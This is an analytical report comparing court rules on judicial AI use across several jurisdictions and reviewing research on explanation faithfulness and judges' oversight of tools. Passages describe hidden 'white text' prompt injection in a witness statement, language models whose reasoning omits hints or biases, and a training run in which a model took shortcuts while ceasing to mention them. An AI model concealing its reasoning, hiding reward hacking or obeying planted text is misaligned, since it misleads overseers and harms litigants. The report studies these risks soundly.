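The Position Statement that the English judiciary published on 9 October 2026 bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, as Scottish Legal News reports. It requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge "remains fully accountable", according to the text quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

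The statement's duty to verify makes it stricter than the UNSW researchers' accountability exception, under which a judge could take responsibility for an output without checking it. Although the statement does not mention opacity, taken literally it would exclude risk scores, because a judge cannot verify a forecast. She can only confirm that the inputs were right and that the tool has performed well in the past. If that counts as verification, the statement allows far more than it first appears to.

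The judiciary's pilots have mostly avoided this difficulty. They covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, accessible writing and administrative work, nearly all of which a human can check against something. The pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much checking their output needed. This partly follows the view that tested results matter most, but while the judiciary requires good results before a tool is used, it still expects the tool to be checked afterwards.

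Judges may use only approved tools. According to Rose, such a tool must keep data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and be unable to access the web. These are all security requirements, and a vendor could meet them without revealing anything about how its model works. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess legal, ethical and other issues before a new product or use goes ahead. It could ask for an explanation then, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports that it has to. The group will also provide a route for escalating concerns, though Scottish Legal News does not say that litigants can use it.

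The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers individual judges' use of AI. Judges need a basic understanding of a tool's capabilities and limits before they use it, and must check any information it gives them before relying on it. They are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They must also "always read the underlying documents", even if they have a summary.

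The word "explainable" appears once in the guidance, in a glossary entry on responsible AI, and no instruction to judges depends on it. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis on the ground that current public chatbots do not analyse convincingly. Better models could remove that objection, but the Position Statement's bar on displacing judicial reasoning would still apply.

Judges also have no general duty to tell the parties that they have used AI. The guidance starts from the older principle that a judge need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. That principle made sense when the preparatory work was a clerk's memo, and it may also be right for an AI summary if the judge has read the documents herself, but the parties cannot tell whether she has. Litigants get less privacy. If a judge suspects that someone without a lawyer has used a chatbot,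 the guidance encourages her to ask about it and about any checks for accuracy.

The guidance warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A landlord could hide an instruction in his witness statement telling the model to play down the tenant's evidence, and the judge might read every visible word without finding it. The guidance stresses her responsibility for material produced in her name, which gives her a reason to compare the model's summary with the evidence. Personal responsibility may not be enough here, and software that strips out hidden text would be a more direct remedy.

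### New South Wales and Victoria

Australian courts agree that generative AI should not decide cases but disagree about how closely it may be involved in the decision. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which the Chief Justice signed in November 2024, apply to every court in the state. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons, or to assess or analyse evidence before giving reasons. They also should not use it to edit or proofread a draft judgment, or enter any part of a draft into such a program.

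The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines of May 2026 prohibit judges from using generative AI for judicial decision-making, but allow them to use a court-approved tool to proofread or to produce summaries and chronologies from the case materials. If a tenant files 300 emails, a Victorian judge may use the tool to produce a chronology. A judge in Sydney probably should not, because the model would have to select the relevant events, and that looks like analysing evidence.

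The New South Wales rule takes more of judges' time but relies less on their ability to notice a tool's mistakes. It also avoids the risk of an AI edit adding a finding of fact. The main exception is secondary legal research, for which judges may use generative AI if they carefully check the results and do not let it replace their own research.

Neither set of guidelines requires a tool to be explainable or deals with a vendor that refuses to explain its tool. New South Wales does ask judges to learn the limits of large language models, including biased or incomplete data, but this general knowledge would not show why a model produced a particular output. The Victorian Law Reform Commission records that the Supreme Court of Victoria's previous guidelines gave a reason for keeping AI out of decisions, which was that AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". The previous guidelines described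 keeping AI out of decisions as current practice. The 2026 guidelines for judges make it a requirement but omit the reason, so the prohibition can stand even if people come to believe that models reason.

Both prohibitions apply only to generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images, so neither clearly covers a conventional risk assessment tool. Victoria's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions, and its judges would need the court's approval to use such a tool in a case. The tools that prompted the American dispute over secrecy could therefore fall outside the strictest part of both sets of rules, though judges would still have to exercise their own judgment.

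Court rules on disclosing AI use mostly concern what others tell the judge. In New South Wales, a judge's staff must tell the judge when they use generative AI for research, and the judge may require litigants to disclose their own use of it. In Victoria, judges decide how much their staff should disclose to them. Neither state's court requires judges to tell the parties what AI they used.

Victoria also has firmer sanctions for lawyers than for judges. The law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* that the court may consider a breach of its practice note when it awards costs. Lawyers who rely on unverified AI output also risk referral to their regulator. The judges' guidelines specify no penalty. Judicial independence is a good reason to be cautious about penalising judges, but without a penalty, compliance depends largely on the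 judge's conscience and the appeal courts.

*'Lack of uniformity'* (Neilson, 2026) covers a speech in which Justice Kyrou described two weaknesses in relying on judges in this way. First, nobody had yet developed comprehensive AI training for Australian judges and tribunal members. Second, vendors build AI into conventional research software, sometimes without disclosing it, so a judge can use AI unintentionally. A judge who does not know she is using AI cannot verify its output. A list of approved tools helps only if the court keeps checking what vendors add to them.

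### Canada, Brazil, India and international guidelines

Canada comes closest to requiring courts to use only explainable tools. In 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's chief justices and associate chief justices, published guidelines for courts. *AI in the courtroom*, by Bikic, describes them as a framework for tools that support judges. One guideline calls for any AI tool used in court applications to be able to explain its "decision-making output" understandably. It makes no exception for cases where a judge is accountable, so on this point the Council is stricter than the UNSW researchers. But the guidelines are advisory, and the phrase "decision-making output" fits a risk score much better than a summary. An explanation can also be understandable without being faithful to how the tool produced its output.

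Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, adopted binding rules in Resolution 615 of March 2025. The resolution lists explainability among what courts should provide, but defines it as a clear understanding of how AI reaches its "decisions" wherever that is technically possible. A court using a large language model could say that this is not possible. The resolution's rules on human control are much stricter. Courts may not use a system whose results a human cannot revise, or one that evaluates people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending as part of the reasoning for a decision. That second ban, like the one Satterthwaite recommends, would cover even a published formula.

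Brazil also has an unusual disclosure rule. A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and audits. An auditor could then look for patterns across many decisions, but a litigant may never learn that AI helped write the judgment against him. The Council's rules do not bind the Supreme Federal Court, which developed VICTOR.

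In India, the Kerala High Court's policy for the state's district courts, issued in July 2025, forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments. Courts must keep a record of each use of AI and of how a human verified the output. These records, like Brazil's, are for the court system, not the parties. Judges and staff who break the policy can face disciplinary action, which the Australian guidelines do not provide for.

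International bodies ask for more openness but cannot impose it. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, include explainability, auditability and human oversight among their principles. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent AI outputs from ever being binding. They would also require courts to be transparent about using generative AI in judicial work and in drafting decisions. In England, by contrast, judges can usually keep their preparatory work private.

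### How far the rules rely on the judge

All these instruments keep a human in charge. The English guidance and the Australian guidelines rely on that person instead of an explanation. They come close to adopting the accountability exception for support tools, with an added duty to check the output. Canada, Brazil, UNESCO and the EU also set expectations for the tool itself.

Those expectations have little force now. The Canadian and UNESCO guidelines are advisory, and the EU's duties start in December 2027. Of the instruments compared here, only Brazil's resolution both binds courts now and calls for explainability, except where it is technically impossible. The review exception has even less support. Litigants can appeal in the ordinary way, but hardly any of the rules give them quick review by a human because a court used AI.

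In the table, a dash marks a point that the provisions described above do not cover.

| Instrument | Explanation of the tool | Responsible human | Review route for litigants | Disclosure to litigants | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the court; litigants can ask about the tool's role | Yes, a competent and trained overseer | Complaint to a regulator, but no fresh decision | Yes, for high-risk tools that help decide cases | Yes, with the main duties from 2 December 2027 |
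| England and Wales, Position Statement (2026) | – | Yes, the judge verifies and approves every output | – | – | A policy for the judiciary |
| England and Wales, guidance (2025) | No | Yes, the judge is personally responsible | No | Not generally | Guidance, no stated penalty |
| New South Wales guidelines (2024) | No | Yes, the judge checks any research output | No | No | Guidelines, no stated penalty |
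| Victorian guidelines (2026) | No | Yes, the judge decides the case | No | No | Mandatory wording, no stated penalty |
| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines (2024) | Yes, an understandable one | – | – | – | No |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 (2025) | Where technically possible | Yes, a human must be able to revise results | – | The judge's choice when AI helps to write a decision | Yes, except on the Supreme Federal Court |
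| Kerala High Court policy (2025) | – | Yes, a human verifies the output | – | – | Yes, with possible disciplinary action |
| UNESCO guidelines (2025) | Yes, as a principle | Yes, as a principle | – | – | No |
| Council of Europe draft guidelines | – | Yes, only courts exercise judicial power | Access to a human judge | Yes, use must be transparent | No |

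## Can AI systems give explanations that are true to how they work?

Neither Canada's guidelines nor Brazil's resolution requires explanations to be faithful. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors worked together, but it can leave out unimportant detail. An explanation of a points table can easily meet this standard. Explanations of complex predictive models can usually meet it only in part, and nobody can currently be sure that a language model's account of its own reasoning meets it at all.

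### Interpretable models

Suppose a court uses the table below to estimate whether a defendant will miss court if released. The table is invented, but real tools such as the PSA have a similar form.

| Factor | Points | This defendant | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 each, up to 6 | 3 on record | 6 |
| Under 25 | 1 | Aged 23 | 1 |
| Another case pending | 1 | Yes | 1 |
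| Current charge is violent | 1 | No | 0 |
| Earlier prison sentence | 1 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **Up to 10** | | **8** |

Suppose also that 30 per cent of released defendants with 7 or 8 points missed court, compared with 18 per cent of those with 5 or 6, and that the court normally releases anyone with 6 points or fewer. The defendant's lawyer can ask for the records behind the three missed court dates on the first line. If one of those dates belongs to another man with the same name, that line drops from 6 points to 4 and the total from 8 to 6, and the court would normally release her client. She doesn't need an expert to show this, and the prosecutor can check her arithmetic.

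Even if all three dates are his, she can argue that he may have been in hospital on one of them, which the table does not take into account. She can also ask why a missed date counts twice as much as a pending case, and demand the data behind that choice. The table does not explain why people who have missed court tend to miss it again, and it may give unfair weight to some factors. But it explains the score faithfully because it is the calculation itself.

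### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS comparisons

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who co-wrote *The Right to a Glass Box*, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions. She criticised the practice of keeping an opaque model and building a simpler one to explain it. The simpler model cannot match the original in every case, because if it did, it could replace the original. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a defendant cannot tell which group his case is in.

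Rudin's argument about mismatches is a little too strong, because an explanation can simplify and still be faithful by Barez and colleagues' standard. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and previous convictions. This claim is easier to test, and researchers have tested it repeatedly with COMPAS.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler methods on defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in about 65 per cent of cases. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time. Groups of people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant and voted, were also right about 67 per cent of the time.

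Rudin's group found three rules that together were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no rearrest for everyone else.

Later work has supported Dressel and Farid's finding about simple formulas more than their finding about people. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results under the same conditions. But algorithms did better than people when people were not told after each prediction whether they had been right, or when they had more information to weigh. In 2022, Caroline Wang, Rudin and colleagues reported that interpretable models predicted reoffending in Florida and Kentucky about as well as complex ones. They also found that models trained in one state did not necessarily work well in the other.

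Based on these studies, a court has little reason to choose a tool like COMPAS over a published table. It also has reason to be wary of both, since a method that is right 67 per cent of the time is wrong about one defendant in three.

### Explaining a complex model after the fact

Some predictive models are too complex to follow, such as the combination of decision trees in the New York bail study. Developers can use a separate technique to explain such a model's outputs afterwards. The most common kind, feature attribution, assigns each fact about the defendant a share of his score. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods.

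LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the defendant's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula roughly describes how the model treats people similar to him. SHAP starts from a reference point, such as the average score, and measures how the score changes as the defendant's facts are added one at a time. A fact's effect can depend on which others were added before it, so SHAP averages that effect over different orders.

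A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the example of a driver fined for running a red light, who would have avoided the fine by stopping. The paper also describes LORE, a method that produces a rule to account for a decision and identifies changes that would have reversed it. LORE needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it can work even when nobody can follow what happens in between.

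A counterfactual explanation tells a defendant what change to his record would have changed the model's output. It is true if someone has checked it by running the altered record through the actual model. But usually many different changes would have had that effect, and the one he hears about may be useless to him. For example, learning that he would have been released if he were ten years older does not help him contest the decision.

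Two correct methods can also give different explanations of the same output. A model might start every defendant at a 10 per cent chance of missing court. It adds 30 percentage points if his record shows a missed court date or a previous conviction, but no more if it shows both. It adds 10 points if he is unemployed. A defendant with all three gets 50 per cent.

| Fact | Fall in the score if only this fact is removed | Share of the credit, averaged over all orders |
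|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 0 | 15 |
| Previous conviction | 0 | 15 |
| Unemployment | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, unemployment appears to be the only fact that matters, but in the last column, which uses SHAP's approach, it appears to matter least. The arithmetic is right in both because they measure different things. If the missed date belongs to another man, the middle column correctly shows that removing it alone would not lower the defendant's score. He might wrongly conclude that the model ignores missed dates, but if the conviction is also a mistake, correcting both records would lower his score from 50 to 20 per cent.

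This is a weakness in the test Deeks suggests, in which a defendant changes one input and runs the tool again. It also means that a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each present the method that suits them, and a judge would need to understand how the methods differ to choose between them.

Explanations of COMPAS can depend heavily on the method used to produce them. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants, based partly on a statistical analysis that linked race to higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in 2020 that the analysis had assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score. Both groups could only approximate the formula from outside because it was secret.

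Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to hide the inputs listed as important in an explanation and measure how much the prediction changes. Researchers can also check whether those inputs alone reproduce the prediction. A court could ask a vendor for these results. But the tests need care when facts overlap, as in the example above, where hiding only the missed date would not change the prediction.

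Asking lawyers whether an explanation seems right does not test whether it is true to how the system works. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines methods that explain predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases by picking out passages. If experts reject the passages, the explanations may be unfaithful, or they may accurately show that the model relies on passages with no legal importance.

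### Why a language model's rationale may not be the cause

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought that often improves the answers. A court would want this kind of explanation if it showed how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out the condition for that: information has to pass from the question into the reasoning text, and from the text into the answer. But a model can also answer directly from the question, which is still available to it when it writes the answer, so the reasoning may fit the answer without having produced it. One way to test for this is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

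Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the calculations inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the explanation left out much of what the model had done.

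Other mismatches are visible in the text. A model may calculate the side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct figure of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A careful reader would notice this, but could not have detected the memorised table from the explanation alone. An explanation of a legal answer could also leave out how the model reached it. If asked whether a landlord must repair a roof, a model might answer yes because the file resembles others in which tenants won, then write a good paragraph applying the lease.

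### How often the reasoning leaves out what mattered

Researchers can measure omissions by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It was only 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion, which is a concern for courts because their files often contain expert opinions.

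These figures depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A different method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. Barez and colleagues, who are critical of chain-of-thought as an explanation, also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such influences significantly more often than other models did.

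A language model's reasoning is often separate from the answer the user reads, and the answer tends to reveal less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4 per cent, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. About two-thirds of the answers left out something that had probably influenced them. Young relied on keywords, some as ordinary as "source" and "pattern", so the figures are approximate. But the gap is large enough that a court using a model should keep the full reasoning as well as the answer.

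Planted hints are artificial, and a court would worry more about influences that arise from the case itself. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision differed within a pair, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

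In one pair, the model's explanation for rejecting one applicant was that his debts were too high for his income, and its explanation for approving the other was that his good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one file. The model considered each version only once, so it may have decided some of these cases differently by chance. In those cases, religion was not a reason missing from the explanation. But chance is very unlikely to account for the overall difference across 2,500 applications.

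In the study closest to a judge's work, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth asked seven models to decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on. They then changed the authority but kept the facts the same. For example, a model might decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated his right to private life, and then whether they violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. Models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs. But on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30 to 76.7 per cent of the time.

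A verdict need not change in every such case, because the same facts can violate both rights or neither. The researchers therefore also looked at contract questions where the two correct answers differed, so the models should always have changed their verdict. The models changed it only 50 to 66.7 per cent of the time. There were 12 such questions for each model, and the models were much smaller than the best now available.

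In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models chose a different legal holding in at most 21.7 per cent of cases. A lawyer could often identify the right holding from the surrounding text, which makes this finding less troubling. But the study as a whole suggests that a correct citation in an AI-drafted judgment is weak evidence that the authority determined the outcome.

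### Training can make explanations better or worse

Training models to reason properly may not solve the problem, because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to leave it out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published in October 2026, gives an example from a small training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well in training without properly doing the task) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

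*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer during the run, although signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

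The run was not part of any model that Google released, and it did not involve legal work. But a vendor might well want to penalise a court tool for mentioning a defendant's ethnicity, and Google's result suggests that the tool could learn to stop mentioning ethnicity while still using it.

Other training has had better results. *JPO* (2026) describes a model trained to predict charges and sentences in criminal cases. In each of 500 cases, legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. The trained model's output changed as the law requires 83 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model without the extra training. Courts would do well to require this kind of test. But passing it does not prove that the written reasoning produced the result, because a points table, which writes no reasoning, could also pass.

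### Explanations built from arguments

Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest that a system instead explain a result by mapping the arguments on each side. In the simplest version, each argument is a point on a diagram and arrows show which arguments attack which. An argument stands only if every argument that attacks it has been defeated. Prajescu and Confalonieri think this suits courts better than other explanations because a litigant can add a counterargument and see whether the result changes.

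In one example, a driver has hit a child who crossed on a red light. The child's side says the driver is at fault. He replies that the child ran out unpredictably, and the child's side answers that he had time to stop. He says he reacted as well as he could, but they say he was distracted. These last two arguments attack each other, so the diagram alone cannot determine which one to accept.

Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the child wins because the child's side has five compatible arguments and the driver's has four. This seems to be a mistake. In the standard theory, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, a set of arguments does not defeat another by being larger, and such a rule would be a poor one for a court. Their diagram allows two outcomes. The claim that the driver is at fault stands if he was distracted and falls if he reacted as well as he could.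 The diagram is still useful because it shows the judge which fact she has to decide.

If software calculates its result from such a diagram, the diagram is a faithful explanation, as a points table is. But someone first has to turn the witness statements into arguments and decide which ones attack each other. If a language model does that, nobody may be able to say why it left an argument out. A diagram drawn up afterwards to explain another model's result could also be as unfaithful as a written rationale. Prajescu and Confalonieri built their examples by hand and did not test the approach on real cases, so the design is promising for narrow disputes but not ready for courts to adopt.

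### When a sound justification is enough

Courts can already get faithful explanations of risk scores calculated from a points table and of listing software that follows fixed rules. With more complex predictive models, they can get true answers to specific questions, such as whether a score would fall if the defendant had missed one fewer court date. They cannot yet rely on a language model's account of why it summarised the evidence or drafted a judgment as it did.

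For a draft judgment, a sound legal justification can largely take the place of a faithful explanation. If the draft says that the lease makes the landlord responsible for the roof, the judge, the parties and an appeal court can all check the lease. If that sentence is correct and the draft deals with the landlord's arguments, it matters much less why the model wrote it. Judges, whose own thinking is also opaque, have to give the same kind of justification.

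A legal justification cannot show that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, so he needs to know what went into the forecast and how often such forecasts are wrong. A justification also doesn't help much with a summary, because a model's reasons for including some documents will not show that it has overlooked another.

Explanations are hardest to check when the decision is discretionary. Where the law allows a judge to grant or refuse bail on the same facts, a language model can write a plausible justification for either result, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for the two loan applicants. An appeal court reading one of those justifications would have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision. To find out, someone would have to run many pairs of cases through the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. A court that plans to use a model for such decisions should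 do this before it starts.

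## Does an accountable judge really check the machine?

When nobody can get a true explanation from a tool, courts rely on the judge who uses it. The accountability exception and most current rules hold her responsible for the result, but this protects litigants only if she catches the tool's mistakes.

### What full accountability would require

Accountability can mean taking the blame afterwards or having control beforehand, and a judge can have one without the other. If a defendant spends three weeks in custody because his score counted another man's missed court date, reprimanding the judge won't give him the three weeks back. An explanation of the score might have let him find the mistake in time. To replace that explanation, the judge's accountability must also help catch such mistakes in time, and the prospect of blame does so only indirectly, by making judges more careful.

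A judge has real control only if three things are true.

1. She knows what the tool contributed. She can't check an AI summary if she believes a clerk wrote it.

2. She has the material and the time to decide without the tool. The power to disregard a summary is worth little to a judge with 3,000 pages of evidence and one free afternoon.

3. Her reasons would still support the decision if someone deleted the tool's output from them. Suppose she refuses bail because the defendant threatened a witness and scored 8. Without the score, the threat may still be enough. If she wrote only that he was high risk, nothing is left.

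An appeal court can read the judge's reasons and test them, but it usually can't tell what she saw or how long she spent on the file. Even a judge who meets all three conditions may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have studied this mostly with risk scores, where they can compare decisions with what defendants later did.

### The Dane County trial

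Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA, the risk tool with a published formula, at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score his risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA. The judge had other information about the case either way.

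*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The judge matched the recommendation three times out of four after seeing it, but would have matched it about 70 per cent of the time anyway. A court that measures a tool's influence by how often its judges agree with it will therefore greatly overestimate that influence, unless the court also knows what they would have decided without the tool.

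Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's overall rate of mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as a mistake to require cash from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or offended. Following the PSA in every case would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have meant requiring cash from more people who did not need the incentive.

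The trial gives the accountability exception some support, since the judge did not rubber-stamp the recommendations. It is weaker evidence about opaque tools, because anyone can look up how the PSA counts missed court dates, and a judge can therefore work out what a score already reflects. The results also come from interim data, and the trial's design may have affected them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns the Dane County cases to simulated judges and argues that the measured effect of a score can depend on how a trial assigns cases to judges.

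### Virginia, and whether overrides help

Judges who often override a tool are exercising control, but they may not be correcting its mistakes. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced nonviolent offenders, hoping to divert a quarter of these offenders from prison or jail. Judges could still impose whatever sentence they thought right. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied the effects using court records rather than a randomised trial, which makes it harder to be sure what the scores caused.

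*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings on risk scores in sentencing. The scores changed sentences for both low-risk and high-risk offenders, but the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Judges gave young defendants more leniency than the tool recommended and Black defendants less.

The two departures should be judged differently. Risk tools usually give younger defendants higher risk scores because young people reoffend more, while many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who departs from the score for that reason is weighing something the tool was not built to measure. No similar reason can justify treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Yet a court that only counted overrides would treat both departures as evidence that judges were exercising healthy independence.

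*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislature had wanted roughly that trade-off, so the judges' independence partly defeated the policy. Whether their independence also made sentencing worse depends on how one weighs less prison time against slightly more reoffending.

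The review also describes a study in which Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined which of 62 bail judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. Those who did seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm did not have, and were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm had the same sort of extra information but used it badly. For example, they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. Even an accountable judge could find out which group she is in only if the court tracked the results of her overrides and showed them to her.

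Results elsewhere vary. When Travis County, Texas, introduced risk assessments for most defendants in 2013, judges detained fewer people before trial, as the county had intended. In a randomised trial of the PSA in Polk County, Iowa, judges made more very lenient and more very harsh decisions, with no matching change in reoffending. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a 2013 estimate that roughly half of the practitioners required to use risk tools complied only formally, often making decisions inconsistent with the tool's result.

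Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time. But studies of risk scores do not measure the temptation to accept a language model's output, which is much greater. A judge can easily ignore a risk score and decide bail as she did before the score existed. A language model's summary or draft saves her hours of work that she would have to do herself if she ignored it.

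### Experiments with language models

Many judges now face that temptation. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that in a survey of US federal judges, more than 60 per cent of the 112 who replied said they had tried at least one popular AI tool at work. The survey's random sample included 502 judges, so the figure could be too high if those who use AI were more likely to reply.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that accountable humans were already doing badly without AI. When a debt collector sues and the defendant does not respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles handle up to 30,000 such requests a year. They have about four minutes per request to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages. Trained research assistants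 needed 14 minutes per request.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as an expired time limit, should have prevented judgment. In 10 per cent, the award should have been smaller, and 32 per cent contained errors that the collector should have had to correct before judgment. These categories may overlap. A judge was responsible for every judgment, but four minutes of staff time was too little for anyone to have real control over them.

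The team then built an assistant that uses a language model to assess whether a case meets each requirement. It shows the reviewer the passages it relied on, once software has confirmed that they appear in the file. In a randomised experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. Averaged over the seven requirements studied, unaided students were right about 88 per cent of the time and assisted students about 94 per cent. Assisted students were also about a quarter faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

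The benefit was less clear for the most serious defects. In 11 reviews per group of files that should have failed outright, the unaided students rejected the case eight times and the assisted students nine. The court had rejected none of the six such cases in a random sample of 92 requests. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from having a checklist and more than twice as long to use it. A court could provide both without AI, if it could afford the staff.

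In the largest experiment with real judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second. A district with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year.

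Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of judges' writing appeared to improve a little. But the fall in appeals does not show that judges were checking the assistant's output. A litigant appeals when he can see something wrong with the judgment, and he can't see from it what evidence a tool left out. More relevantly, the specific training moved judges towards tasks such as improving their own text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers take longer to verify. This helps a judge stay in control, because she is more likely to check work that she can check quickly.

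### Does seeing an explanation make people check more?

Deeks expects judges who see an explanation to question a tool more. Recent experiments outside the law offer mixed support for this. In one, 228 experienced evaluators assessed entries to an innovation competition with no AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

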